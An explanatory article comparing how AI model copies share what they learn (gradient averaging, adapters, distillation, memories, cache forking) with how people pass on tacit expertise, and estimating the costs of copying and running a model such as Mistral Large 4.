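# How AI copies share skills, weights and memories

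## What it means for AI copies to share what they learn

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and a computer can copy that file exactly. A surgeon, by contrast, has to teach her skills by showing and explaining them, and her pupils need years of practice before they can work as she does. Many copies of an AI model can run at the same time, so researchers have asked whether the copies could pool what each one learns, letting one copy's experience improve them all. Companies already rely on one kind of pooling to train large models. Other kinds exist mainly in experiments, and some can damage the model they are meant to improve.

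### Weights, instances and contexts

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between two units has a weight that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. At an *MIT Technology Review* conference in May 2023, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimated that systems like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had about a trillion connections. Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* is an automatic transcript of the talk.

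Hinton also explained there how training sets the weights. Suppose a network has to decide whether a picture shows a bird. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, gives the network 30,000 numbers to start from. The weights begin as random values, so for a photograph of a bird the output is a useless 0.5, halfway between yes and no. The training program then works out, for every weight in the network, which small change would move the output from 0.5 to 0.501. The full list of these changes, one for each weight, is the *gradient*. The method that finds it, by sending the error backwards from the output through the layers, is backpropagation. The program makes the changes, takes another picture and repeats the whole procedure a very large number of times. In symbols, each step is

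w_new = w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L(w) for the error on the data at hand and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because ∇L, as mathematicians define it, points towards greater error. A language model learns by the same procedure from a different question: given the words so far, which word comes next?

Training usually happens in stages. A model first trains for a long time on a huge body of text, then goes through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on narrower data, such as medical questions or well-written computer code. Some fine-tuning uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. Fine-tuning can change every weight. Engineers can also leave the base model as it is and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights for one skill. The most common type is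 LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A *checkpoint* is a saved version of the weights from any point in training.

The developer then normally freezes the weights and releases the model, and the weights stay the same however people use it. Each session runs in an *instance*, and thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once. Each instance has its own *context*, the text it can read, which includes the user's request, any documents, and the instance's earlier output. A fuller context often improves its work. If a user supplies three invoices with the correct accounting codes, the instance will probably code the fourth one correctly. This is *in-context learning*, and it does not change the weights.

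An instance's improvement lasts only as long as the session. Suppose an instance spends an afternoon on a company's software and finds, after several failures, that the tests pass only if someone restarts a certain server first. The context is lost when the session ends, so an instance that starts from the same weights the next morning has to discover this again unless somebody saved a note. Developers accept this loss because they can test one fixed version and know that the public gets the same one, and because a single set of weights can serve every customer without carrying one customer's secrets to the next.

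A person's brain keeps learning as they work, while a released AI model's weights almost always stay fixed. Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* profile of Hinton, which Chip Scanlan later annotated for Nieman Storyboard, opens by describing neurons whose connections strengthen or fade with every action and thought.

### Hinton's two paths to intelligence

The best-known argument that AI copies have an advantage over people comes from Geoffrey Hinton. After leaving Google in the spring of 2023, he lectured on it under the title "Two Paths to Intelligence", including in Cambridge that May. For a July keynote to computational linguists with the same title, he promised to discuss the main differences between digital and biological intelligences (Hinton, 2023).

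The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) includes Hinton's own summary of his Cambridge lecture, which starts with the drawbacks of digital computing. Digital chips use a lot of energy, and factories have to make them very precisely. In return, the same computation can run on physically different machines, so if one machine is destroyed, the model can run on another as long as someone has kept the weights.

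The other path is analogue hardware, which computes directly with physical quantities such as voltages and exploits the quirks of its own components. It could run on very little power, but weights that suit one device's quirks are no use in another, and the learned knowledge is lost when the device fails. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, and brains also work this way. A younger analogue computer could still learn from an ageing one by imitating its outputs. He likens this to education, "a slow and painful process".

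Digital copies have a quicker method, which Hinton described to the *MIT Technology Review* audience using 10,000 copies of one model, each looking at a different part of the data. Each copy computes how it would change the weights, and then all of them apply the average change. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in each of three copies, and after reading different texts they compute changes of +0.004, −0.001 and +0.003. The average is +0.002, so the weight becomes 0.502 in all three. The copies are identical again, and each has a weight that reflects texts it never read. In Coconote's transcript, Hinton illustrates the benefit by comparing a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. The second doctor will have noticed regularities that are invisible in a small sample.

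The 2023 summaries contain no figures for how much the copies exchange, but Hinton gave some in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). A sentence carries roughly 100 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), even if the listener understands it perfectly. Copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits each time they average their gradients, which makes the ratio at least ten billion to one. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* of June 2025, Hinton had called digital models "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Canada, he put the figure in the billions. None of these numbers is a measurement. They compare the most that copies could share with what a sentence contains, and it would take experiments to find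 out how much of that capacity a real update uses.

The most vivid version of the argument also comes from the Queen's lecture, at least according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unsigned summary. A new student arrives at a university that offers a thousand courses and joins a gang of a thousand people, each of whom takes one course. After a few years all of them know the content of all thousand courses, because they kept sharing weights along the way. Sharing throughout matters, because if the students studied alone for years and averaged their weights only at the end, the arithmetic would be the same but the result might not be. Whether such late averaging works is a separate experimental question.

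The reason lies in a fact about gradients. Suppose N copies start a step with the same weights w, and copy i computes the gradient of its error L_i on its own data. Then

(1/N) Σ ∇L_i(w) = ∇[(1/N) Σ L_i(w)]

The average of the separate gradients equals the gradient on all the data together. Ten thousand copies that average their gradients after every step therefore do the same thing as one model that reads ten thousand passages before each change to its weights. The process is both a community of minds learning together and a fast way to read a lot of text. The equation holds only while every copy has the same weights w. Once copies have taken many steps without averaging, each gradient is computed at different weights, and the average is not guaranteed to be useful.

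The equation also shows a limit to Hinton's remark that "whenever one of them learns anything all the others know it", because averaging favours what many copies have seen over what one copy has found. Suppose one copy in 10,000 comes across a rare fact and computes a change of +0.004 to some weight, while the other copies compute no change there. After averaging, that weight changes by only 0.0000004 in every copy. Engineers can partly compensate by taking larger steps, but a rare fact will usually have to appear many times before it changes the weights much.

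Hinton's evidence is how much chatbots know. In the abstract for his MIT talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he says chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn "thousands of times more" than any one person because of sharing by averaging. In the Bristol abstract he more cautiously calls it "one reason". That claim is easier to defend, because he also suspects that backpropagation is a better learning algorithm than the brain's, since it packs so much knowledge into a trillion connections, while a brain has about 100 trillion. The breadth of a chatbot's knowledge doesn't show how much is due to the algorithm and how much to the copies. Chatbots also acquire that knowledge from text, so its breadth is weaker evidence about skills that people learn by doing.

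### Copying, combining, and learning on the job

"AI copies can share what they learn" can mean three things: whoever holds the weights can copy a skill the weights contain, copies can learn in parallel and combine the results, or copies can do this continuously while they work. People often argue for the third with evidence for the first two, and the evidence is very different in each case.

A trained skill can be copied by copying the model's weights, as every company that serves a model to millions of users does. Identical weights do not always give identical answers, though, because most systems choose among likely words at random and small rounding differences arise between machines. Copying the weights also transfers only what the weights contain. The instance that found out about the server had that information in its context, so even a thousand new copies of the model would lack it.

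There is strong evidence that AI copies can learn in parallel within a single training run. Developers train large models on many processors at once and combine the gradients as they go. This is the process Hinton describes, and the "thousands of identical digital agents" in his MIT abstract are copies inside a training run, not assistants with customers. Engineers choose the data in advance, mix it thoroughly and synchronize the copies at short intervals. The evidence is weaker when these conditions don't hold, for example when copies train apart for a long time, or on very different subjects, and someone tries to combine them afterwards.

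Continuous learning on the job gives up nearly all of those conditions. Experience arrives in whatever order users bring it, and much of it comes without a reliable sign of whether the work was good. A network that trains only on new material can lose old abilities sharply, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A model that changes every hour is also no longer the one its developer tested. *Continual learning*, the field that studies how models can learn from a stream of experience while keeping earlier abilities, has partial remedies, but frozen weights are still the norm.

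Hinton's account in the 2023 talk fits this. He expected digital intelligence first to absorb everything people had written, which he thought chatbots were doing "in a fairly slow way", and then to start getting direct experience of the world and learn much faster. The second step was a forecast, and GPT-4's knowledge of what people had written is not evidence for it.

### The routes from one copy to another

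Averaging gradients is one of several ways for one model to pass what it learns to another. These methods differ in what they transfer and in how similar the two models must be.

| Route | What moves | What the receiver must have in common with the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Whole weights | The complete file of numbers | Hardware and software that can run the same network; no earlier training |
| Gradient updates | A proposed change to each weight | The same network design and the same, or nearly the same, current weights |
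| Merged fine-tunes | The weights of separately trained models, or their differences from the base model (*task vectors*) | The same network design and, as a rule, the same base model |
| Written memories | Notes, rules, instructions, sometimes code | Access to the text, and enough ability to understand and use it |
| Imitation of outputs (*distillation*) | Answers, or probabilities for each possible answer | A comparable task and form of output; the weights can be entirely different |

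People can share what they learn only through written memories, speech, demonstration and imitation. Digital models can learn more from imitation than people do. Stellar Moments reports Hinton's explanation that a teacher model can supply a probability for each of some 32,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), while an ordinary lesson supplies only the right token. Even the tiny probabilities are informative. If the right answer is a BMW, a good model will rate a garbage truck as a far more likely mistake than a carrot, which teaches the pupil model something about vehicles.

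Written memories are the slowest channel in Hinton's terms, since they pass on information a sentence at a time. But they are the only route in the table that lets an instance share what it learned this afternoon while the weights stay frozen. A note about the server takes a few dozen words, and any instance that can read it, including one of a different model, can use it the next morning.

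## How people pass on expertise, and how long it takes

Hinton's comparison between minds and digital copies depends on how well people teach one another by talking, showing and writing. Researchers have measured some parts of this, such as the speed of speech. The best evidence on other parts comes from scientists' often difficult attempts to learn techniques from one another, and from how long professions take to train their members.

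### How much speech carries

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how fast speech conveys information. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, with nearly the same content in each language, and counted the syllables per second. They then used separate collections of written text to calculate how much information a syllable carries in each language. The harder a syllable is to predict from the one before it, the more information it carries. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, equivalent to a choice among 32 to 256 equally likely possibilities.

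The information rate is the number of syllables per second times the bits per syllable. Spanish speakers produce many light syllables and Vietnamese speakers fewer, heavier ones, so the products end up close together. The average was 39 bits a second, with a standard deviation of about 5. Eight hours of speech at that rate therefore carries

39 × 60 × 60 × 8 = 1,123,200 bits

or about 1.1 million bits, which would fit in a file of 140 kilobytes. A real day of teaching would carry less, because Coupé and colleagues left out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds, and nobody talks for eight hours without stopping. Their method also judges how predictable a syllable is only from its neighbour within the word. A listener who knows the subject can predict much more, and so learns less from each syllable. The rate fits Hinton's figure of 100 bits for a sentence, which would take about two and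 a half seconds to say.

The estimate is lower still for everything a person does deliberately. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put human information throughput at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. For comparison, a high-quality video stream carries roughly 8 million bits a second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. A fast typist produces about 10 bits a second, because 120 words a minute is about ten characters a second, and English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines the rate as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. The choice of key therefore counts as information, but small variations in the finger's path to that key do not.

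According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. If they are right, a surgeon uses far more information to move her hands than she could ever put into words for a pupil.

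### What the laser builders could not learn from paper

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have *tacit knowledge*, which he summed up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. Their 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few can say how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

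Harry Collins, another sociologist, studied tacit knowledge by following the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Such lasers are hard to build because a strong current through dense gas tends to collapse into a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment was cheap, between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. From the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. He could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked.

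Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every successful laboratory had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve links he traced involved a person moving to work in the other laboratory. Go-betweens were no use unless they had built a laser themselves. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one, and failed.

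The circuit diagram was correct, but it did not show that the capacitor had to be close to the top electrode. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that a builder with only the diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) would be too high for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

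Sometimes the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. A scientist at Origin saw that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then considered insignificant, and he noticed this only because of his experience. Experts also made unimportant details seem essential. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that believed this could not make them. A second British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved about six months and £2,000.

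Competition between the universities was an obstacle as well as tacit knowledge. Scientists admitted to answering visitors' questions without volunteering anything more, and the early articles served mostly to claim priority. Some of the missing knowledge could therefore have been written down but was withheld on purpose. Secrecy cannot explain the transformer, though, or the British group that built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run, and gave up. Collins also acknowledges that he chose a new, experimental field where the effect would be unusually easy to see. One later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that used it still began by telephoning the authors, and changed the electrode material as a result.

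The delay can last much longer than a few months. Russian physicists measured sapphire's quality factor, which is how well it keeps vibrating, about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat the result, in the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of this delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached Western physicists.

### Whether a country could forget how to build the bomb

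Knowledge that exists only in people can also disappear with them. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) includes a study, written with Spinardi, that examines whether the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons could be lost this way. They interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. The basic physics had been public for decades, and the laboratories had detailed computer models of explosions. But the designers insisted that the models left out important physics and that using them took judgement, which new designers learned face to face from senior ones. One designer had tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook and could not, because "it's too dynamic". The designers estimated that a newcomer, even one with a background in the relevant physics, needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United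 States had roughly fifty to seventy such experts in the late 1980s.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also studied countries that started with explicit knowledge of the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet project to copy it had some of Europe's best physicists and was Stalin's top priority, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on that project. They conclude from this that if designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work.

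The case is weaker than the one for the laser. Making plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, which accounts for much of the four years. The designers were also arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, which gave them a reason to stress how much depended on experience. MacKenzie acknowledges this, and also the more awkward fact that the first test of every overseas programme seems to have succeeded, which would be surprising if local, unwritten knowledge were indispensable. Written knowledge evidently gave these countries much of what they needed, and they had to work out the rest by trial and error.

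### How long training takes

The training time officially required for ordinary professions is of the same order as the bomb designers' estimates. To certify a general surgeon, the American Board of Surgery requires at least five years of residency (supervised work in a hospital) and 850 operations. Residency follows four years of medical school and usually a four-year degree, so a surgeon finishes about 13 years after high school. The US Federal Aviation Administration normally requires 1,500 hours of flying for the certificate that airline pilots need. Most of the training time in both professions is practice. Listening alone would not teach a resident to operate, even if they heard eight hours of talk a day, 250 days a year, for five years, or about 1.4 billion bits.

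Researchers seem to be taking longer to reach the frontier of their fields. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation is born knowing nothing but has more to learn than the one before. People can respond by studying for longer before they contribute, or by learning a narrower area and working in larger teams. Jones found both responses in US patent records. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, while inventors became more specialised and their teams grew. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that Nobel laureates and other famous inventors were about six years older when they did their great work at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. Ages could also rise for other reasons, such as employers demanding more degrees, but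 that would not by itself explain why the teams grew.

### What a private teacher adds

Good teaching can speed up learning, and the best-known estimate of the effect comes from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984) he reported experiments in which the average pupil with a personal tutor did two standard deviations better than the average pupil in an ordinary class of about thirty, and so better than 98 per cent of that class.

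Later researchers have found smaller effects. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of studies of human tutoring found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations, which would put the average pupil above about 79 per cent of the class. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring in schools and found 0.37, or about 64 per cent. Bloom's tutored pupils also had to show that they had mastered each unit before moving on, and his experiments were short and tested material the pupils had just learned. The trials in the 2020 review are a better guide to what a school could expect. An effect of 0.37 is still large by the standards of education research, but a tutor usually helps one pupil or a small group at a time, and has to spend the same hours again with the next.

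### What organisations forget

Companies learn as well, and they can lose what they learned. In the Second World War several American shipyards built the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel, to nearly the same design, and the hours of labour per ship fell as the yards gained experience. Argote, Beckman and Epple, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), used the yards' records to estimate how long the experience lasted. They described a yard's stock of knowledge in month t as

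K_t = λK_{t−1} + q_t

where q_t is that month's output and λ is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. If yards never forgot, λ would be 1. The estimate was about 0.75, and because 0.75 multiplied by itself twelve times is about 0.03, only some 3 per cent of a yard's knowledge would remain after a year without production.

The rates at which workers joined and left the yards did not explain the loss of knowledge. Peter Thompson reanalysed the Liberty ships in 2007 with fuller records and estimated that the yards forgot much more slowly than the earlier analysis had found. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, though both analyses point to some forgetting. Darr, Argote and Epple found in 1995 that pizza shops also lost knowledge quickly. The shops learned from others with the same franchise owner, whose managers met and telephoned each other, but not from shops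 with a different owner, even though all sold the same product under the same brand.

### Where people do well

Measuring communication in bits per second understates how much people can pass on, because listeners already have much of the knowledge involved. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, struggled with a problem in fluid dynamics because their approach was too formal. MacKenzie reports that most of the simple ideas that gave them a real understanding came from discussions with a visiting British expert, Geoffrey Taylor. A few conversations were enough because the physicists already knew nearly everything else they needed. Taylor could also respond to their particular mistakes, while a textbook gives every reader the same explanation.

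People also need little experience to pick up some skills. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency says the average learner takes about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice to learn to drive. Learners can do this because they already have about seventeen years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do.

Writing can tell any number of people a fact at once, at almost no cost per reader. Most British laser scientists first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, where they read that something many had thought impossible could be done. Learning to build one took longer, because each laboratory had to send someone to see a working laser and then practise until its own worked.

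## Copying a trained model and what each extra copy costs

A company can download a trained AI model in minutes or hours. Most of the cost comes later, because each copy needs expensive hardware for as long as it runs.

### Sending the file and loading it

Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because it is an *open-weight* model, meaning the public can download its weights. The French company Mistral released them on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The licence lets companies run and modify the model, but they need a separate agreement to sell access to it as a service.

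The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral (2026). Parameters are essentially the weights, so at one byte (eight bits) each the file contains

1.05 × 10¹² × 8 = 8.4 × 10¹² bits

A link that carries 100 gigabits (10¹¹ bits) a second would send this in 84 seconds. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives the size of the official one-byte version as slightly over a terabyte, which agrees with the estimate. It also gives about 610 gigabytes for an official version that stores most weights in four bits, which would take about 49 seconds to send.

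Few people can download from a public server that quickly. Spheron, a cloud company, allows one to two hours to download the 675 gigabytes of the previous model, Mistral Large 3, which implies a speed of about 0.75 to 1.5 gigabits a second. Mistral Large 4 would take between one and a half and three hours at that speed. The 84-second figure is more realistic for copying between machines in one data centre.

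The server then loads the weights from disk into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that run the model. A fast solid-state drive reads about seven gigabytes a second, so one drive would take two and a half minutes to load the larger file, and several drives in parallel would take less. This figure is calculated from hardware speeds, and a slow disk could make loading take ten times as long. The serving program also takes time to start.

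Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its specialised parts, called experts. news.at reports that each step uses four of 128 experts plus one that is always active, so the model uses about 52 billion parameters at a time. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral specifies four NVIDIA B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs for the 610-gigabyte version.

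Other developers have compressed the weights further, to as little as 233 gigabytes. Spider's Web reports that the model can run on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. Compression rounds the weights, however, so a compressed file only approximates the original. Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much quality these smaller versions lose.

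### What a day of work costs

Suppose an instance writes 50 tokens a second for eight hours. It produces

50 × 60 × 60 × 8 = 1,440,000 tokens

or roughly a million words. The speed is plausible, since NVIDIA quotes results for Mistral Large 3 at 40 tokens a second per user. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, so the day's writing costs about $3.

An agent, an instance that uses tools to carry out a task, also has to read, which can cost more. Each time it runs a command or opens a document, the program that controls it normally sends the model a new request containing the whole context so far. Suppose the agent makes 1,440 requests in the day. Each one produces 1,000 tokens of output and adds 2,000 tokens of new material, such as the result of a command. The program trims the context from time to time, keeping it at an average of 100,000 tokens. Mistral charges much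 less for text that its servers have recently processed and still hold in a *cache*, a temporary store.

| What the agent uses | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.44 million | $2.10 | $3.02 |
| New input | 2.88 million | $0.70 | $2.02 |
| Cached input | 144 million | $0.07 | $10.08 |
| Total | | | $15.12 |

If the server had to process the whole context again each time, the total would be about $106. The actual daily cost depends heavily on the task. A real agent spends some of its time waiting for tools, so it produces fewer tokens, but a stronger model may cost several times as much per token. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 ranks only fifth among open-weight models on a general index of ability.

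The price is this low because many instances share one loaded copy of the weights, and the server processes their tokens together in batches. Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* lists $10 an hour for renting a B200 for training. At that rate, four B200s cost $320 for eight hours. A company that rents them for one agent pays the full $320, and it would need about 21 such agents working at once to match Mistral's price.

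### Copying a session in the middle of its work

Engineers can also use the cache to copy a running session. As a language model reads, it computes lists of numbers for each token at every layer of the network, and it reuses them whenever it produces a later token. The server keeps these lists in memory, as the cache, to avoid recomputing them. Engineers can *fork* the session by starting a second session from the same cache. Both sessions then have everything the first one had read and written up to that point.

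In a long session, the cache can take up nearly as much memory as the weights. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters and 32 layers, stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up about 13 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. Memory for the cache therefore limits how many long sessions one server can hold. vLLM's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes a larger model whose 134 gigabytes of weights fit on one B200 GPU but leave little room for a long context.

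Forked sessions can save money by sharing the cache of the text they have in common. Suppose an agent has read 200,000 tokens of a company's code, and an engineer forks the session ten times to try different repairs. At Mistral's prices, rereading the code in all ten sessions would cost $1.40 in total, while reading it from the cache would cost $0.14.

A cache is useful only to a model with the same weights, so a different model can read the text of the session but has to compute its own cache. Forking does not copy the agent's computer, so the engineer also has to duplicate the files, or the ten sessions will overwrite one another's changes.

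### What makes up an expert agent

An AI agent that does a skilled job usually needs more than a trained model. For example, an agent that processes a company's invoices gets general abilities, such as reading a table and writing clearly, from its base weights. An adapter may add knowledge of the company's accounting codes. Its instructions might require it to ask a manager about any invoice above £10,000, and a skill file might describe how to handle foreign sales tax. Its memories are notes from earlier sessions, for instance that one supplier often sends the same invoice twice. It also has permission to use tools, such as the company's accounting software.

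All of these except the permission are files, which a computer can copy exactly, but some would be less useful at another company. The base weights would be equally useful there, and so would the tax instructions if the company operates under the same law. The accounting codes would probably be wrong, and the note about the supplier would be irrelevant or misleading. The new company also has to connect the agent to its own software and decide what it may do. Skill files and memories are easy to copy, but they cause problems when many instances write to the same store.

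Exact copies also have the same faults. If the adapter learned from a mislabelled set of invoices, all thousand copies will tend to make the same mistake, whereas a thousand human bookkeepers would make many different ones. If two copies can pay bills from the same account, both may pay the same invoice unless the software stops them.

### How an adapter works

An adapter lets a company store a specialised skill without storing another full model. Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a large table of weights W, a *matrix*. Full fine-tuning changes W itself. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published by an AI company in September 2025, writes the result as

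W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant that scales the change. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. If A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, together they have

2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights

or 1/128 as many. The number 16 is the adapter's *rank*. The computer multiplies x by A, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 16, then by B, which turns the 16 into 4,096 again. It scales these and adds them to the ordinary output Wx.

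An adapter's small size limits the changes it can make. In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row, such as (0.1, 0, 0.3), and B is a single column, such as (1, 2, 0). Their product changes the first row of W by (0.1, 0, 0.3) and the second by (0.2, 0, 0.6), and leaves the third unchanged. The change to each row must be a multiple of A. A rank-16 adapter can combine 16 such rows, while full fine-tuning can change every weight independently.

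Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the model behaves exactly like the base model. The training program then computes gradients for A and B only. Thinking Machines calculates that one training pass through an N by N matrix takes 3N² multiplications and additions with full fine-tuning, and 2N² + 6NR with an adapter of rank R. In the example above, the adapter needs about 67 per cent as much computation. The memory saving is greater, because full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for every weight in the model during training.

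A rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, according to Thinking Machines. A rank-16 adapter would therefore have about 48 million. At two bytes per parameter, the file would be 96 megabytes, 0.6 per cent of the size of the base model. A 100-gigabit link could send it in less than a hundredth of a second.

One server can also hold many adapters alongside a single base model. It computes Wx for a whole batch of requests, then adds the correction from the adapter that each request needs. A hundred fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B would take up 1.6 terabytes, but one base model with a hundred rank-16 adapters would take up less than 26 gigabytes. An adapter needs a base model and normally works only with the one it was trained on. Adding several adapters together can combine their skills, but sometimes it degrades those skills.

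### When an adapter is as good as full fine-tuning

An adapter can match full fine-tuning if it has room for what the model needs to learn, but early experiments gave conflicting results on how often this happens. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several of them. Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3 with adapters of rank 1 to 8. With a smaller model, Ding and colleagues found that adapters did 1.96 points worse on average over more than 100 tasks. Biderman and colleagues found a larger gap in code and mathematics that even rank 256 did not always close.

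Thinking Machines attributes part of the disagreement to how researchers trained the adapters. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every case. The best rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so an experiment that uses the same rate for both can make adapters look worse than they are. Adapters also did worse when they covered only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and left out the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. With good settings, adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently when the data exceeded their capacity.

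Thinking Machines also gives a rough way to estimate that capacity. Language datasets contain about one bit of new information per token, and earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about two bits per parameter. By this estimate, adapters for Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 6 million bits at rank 1, 24 million at rank 4 and 48 million at rank 8. Baseten (2025), which sells model hosting, trained adapters to write up clinical notes from examples with about 1,000 output tokens each. With 30,000 examples, or about 30 million output tokens, ranks 1 and 4 began to do worse than full fine-tuning, while rank 8 matched it. The estimate predicts this for a model of Llama's size, but the agreement may be partly luck, since an adapter's capacity depends on the size of the model and the estimate assumes that the adapter memorises everything.

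Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity. The methods Thinking Machines tested give one reward at the end of each attempt, which supplies roughly one bit. Its mathematics experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in a separate experiment, which used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B on human preferences.

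Newer experiments by Fireworks AI, which sells both kinds of training, show that a gap between them can have several causes. The company compared the methods on three artificial tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. On one, tracing a short program step by step, full fine-tuning led by 31 points until the researchers tuned the learning rates, which nearly closed the gap. On another, assigning a processor's storage slots to values, raising the adapter's rank from 32 to 128 added eight points. When one adapter had to learn all three tasks with only the amount of training meant for one, full fine-tuning finished 4.29 points ahead of the best adapter. That comparison comes from a single run, and the gap disappeared when each task got its original amount of training.

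Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can score similarly on a task yet have weight matrices with very different structure, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. The models could therefore behave differently on other tasks, which a company would have to test separately.

### Whether the cost is negligible

People sometimes say that AI copies an expert at negligible cost. This is true of copying the file but not of producing the expert or running it. If producing the expert costs F, all its copies together work H hours, and each hour costs r to run, the average cost per hour is

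F/H + r

Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 NVIDIA chips. Renting that many at Fireworks AI's price of $10 per chip per hour would cost about $900,000 a day. A large buyer would pay less, but the estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. Suppose training costs $100 million (F) and running a copy costs $1.89 per hour of work (r), which is $15.12 a day divided by eight hours. Each hour of work then costs about $102 in total if the copies work a million hours between them, and $1.99 if they work a billion, but more use can never bring it below $1.89.

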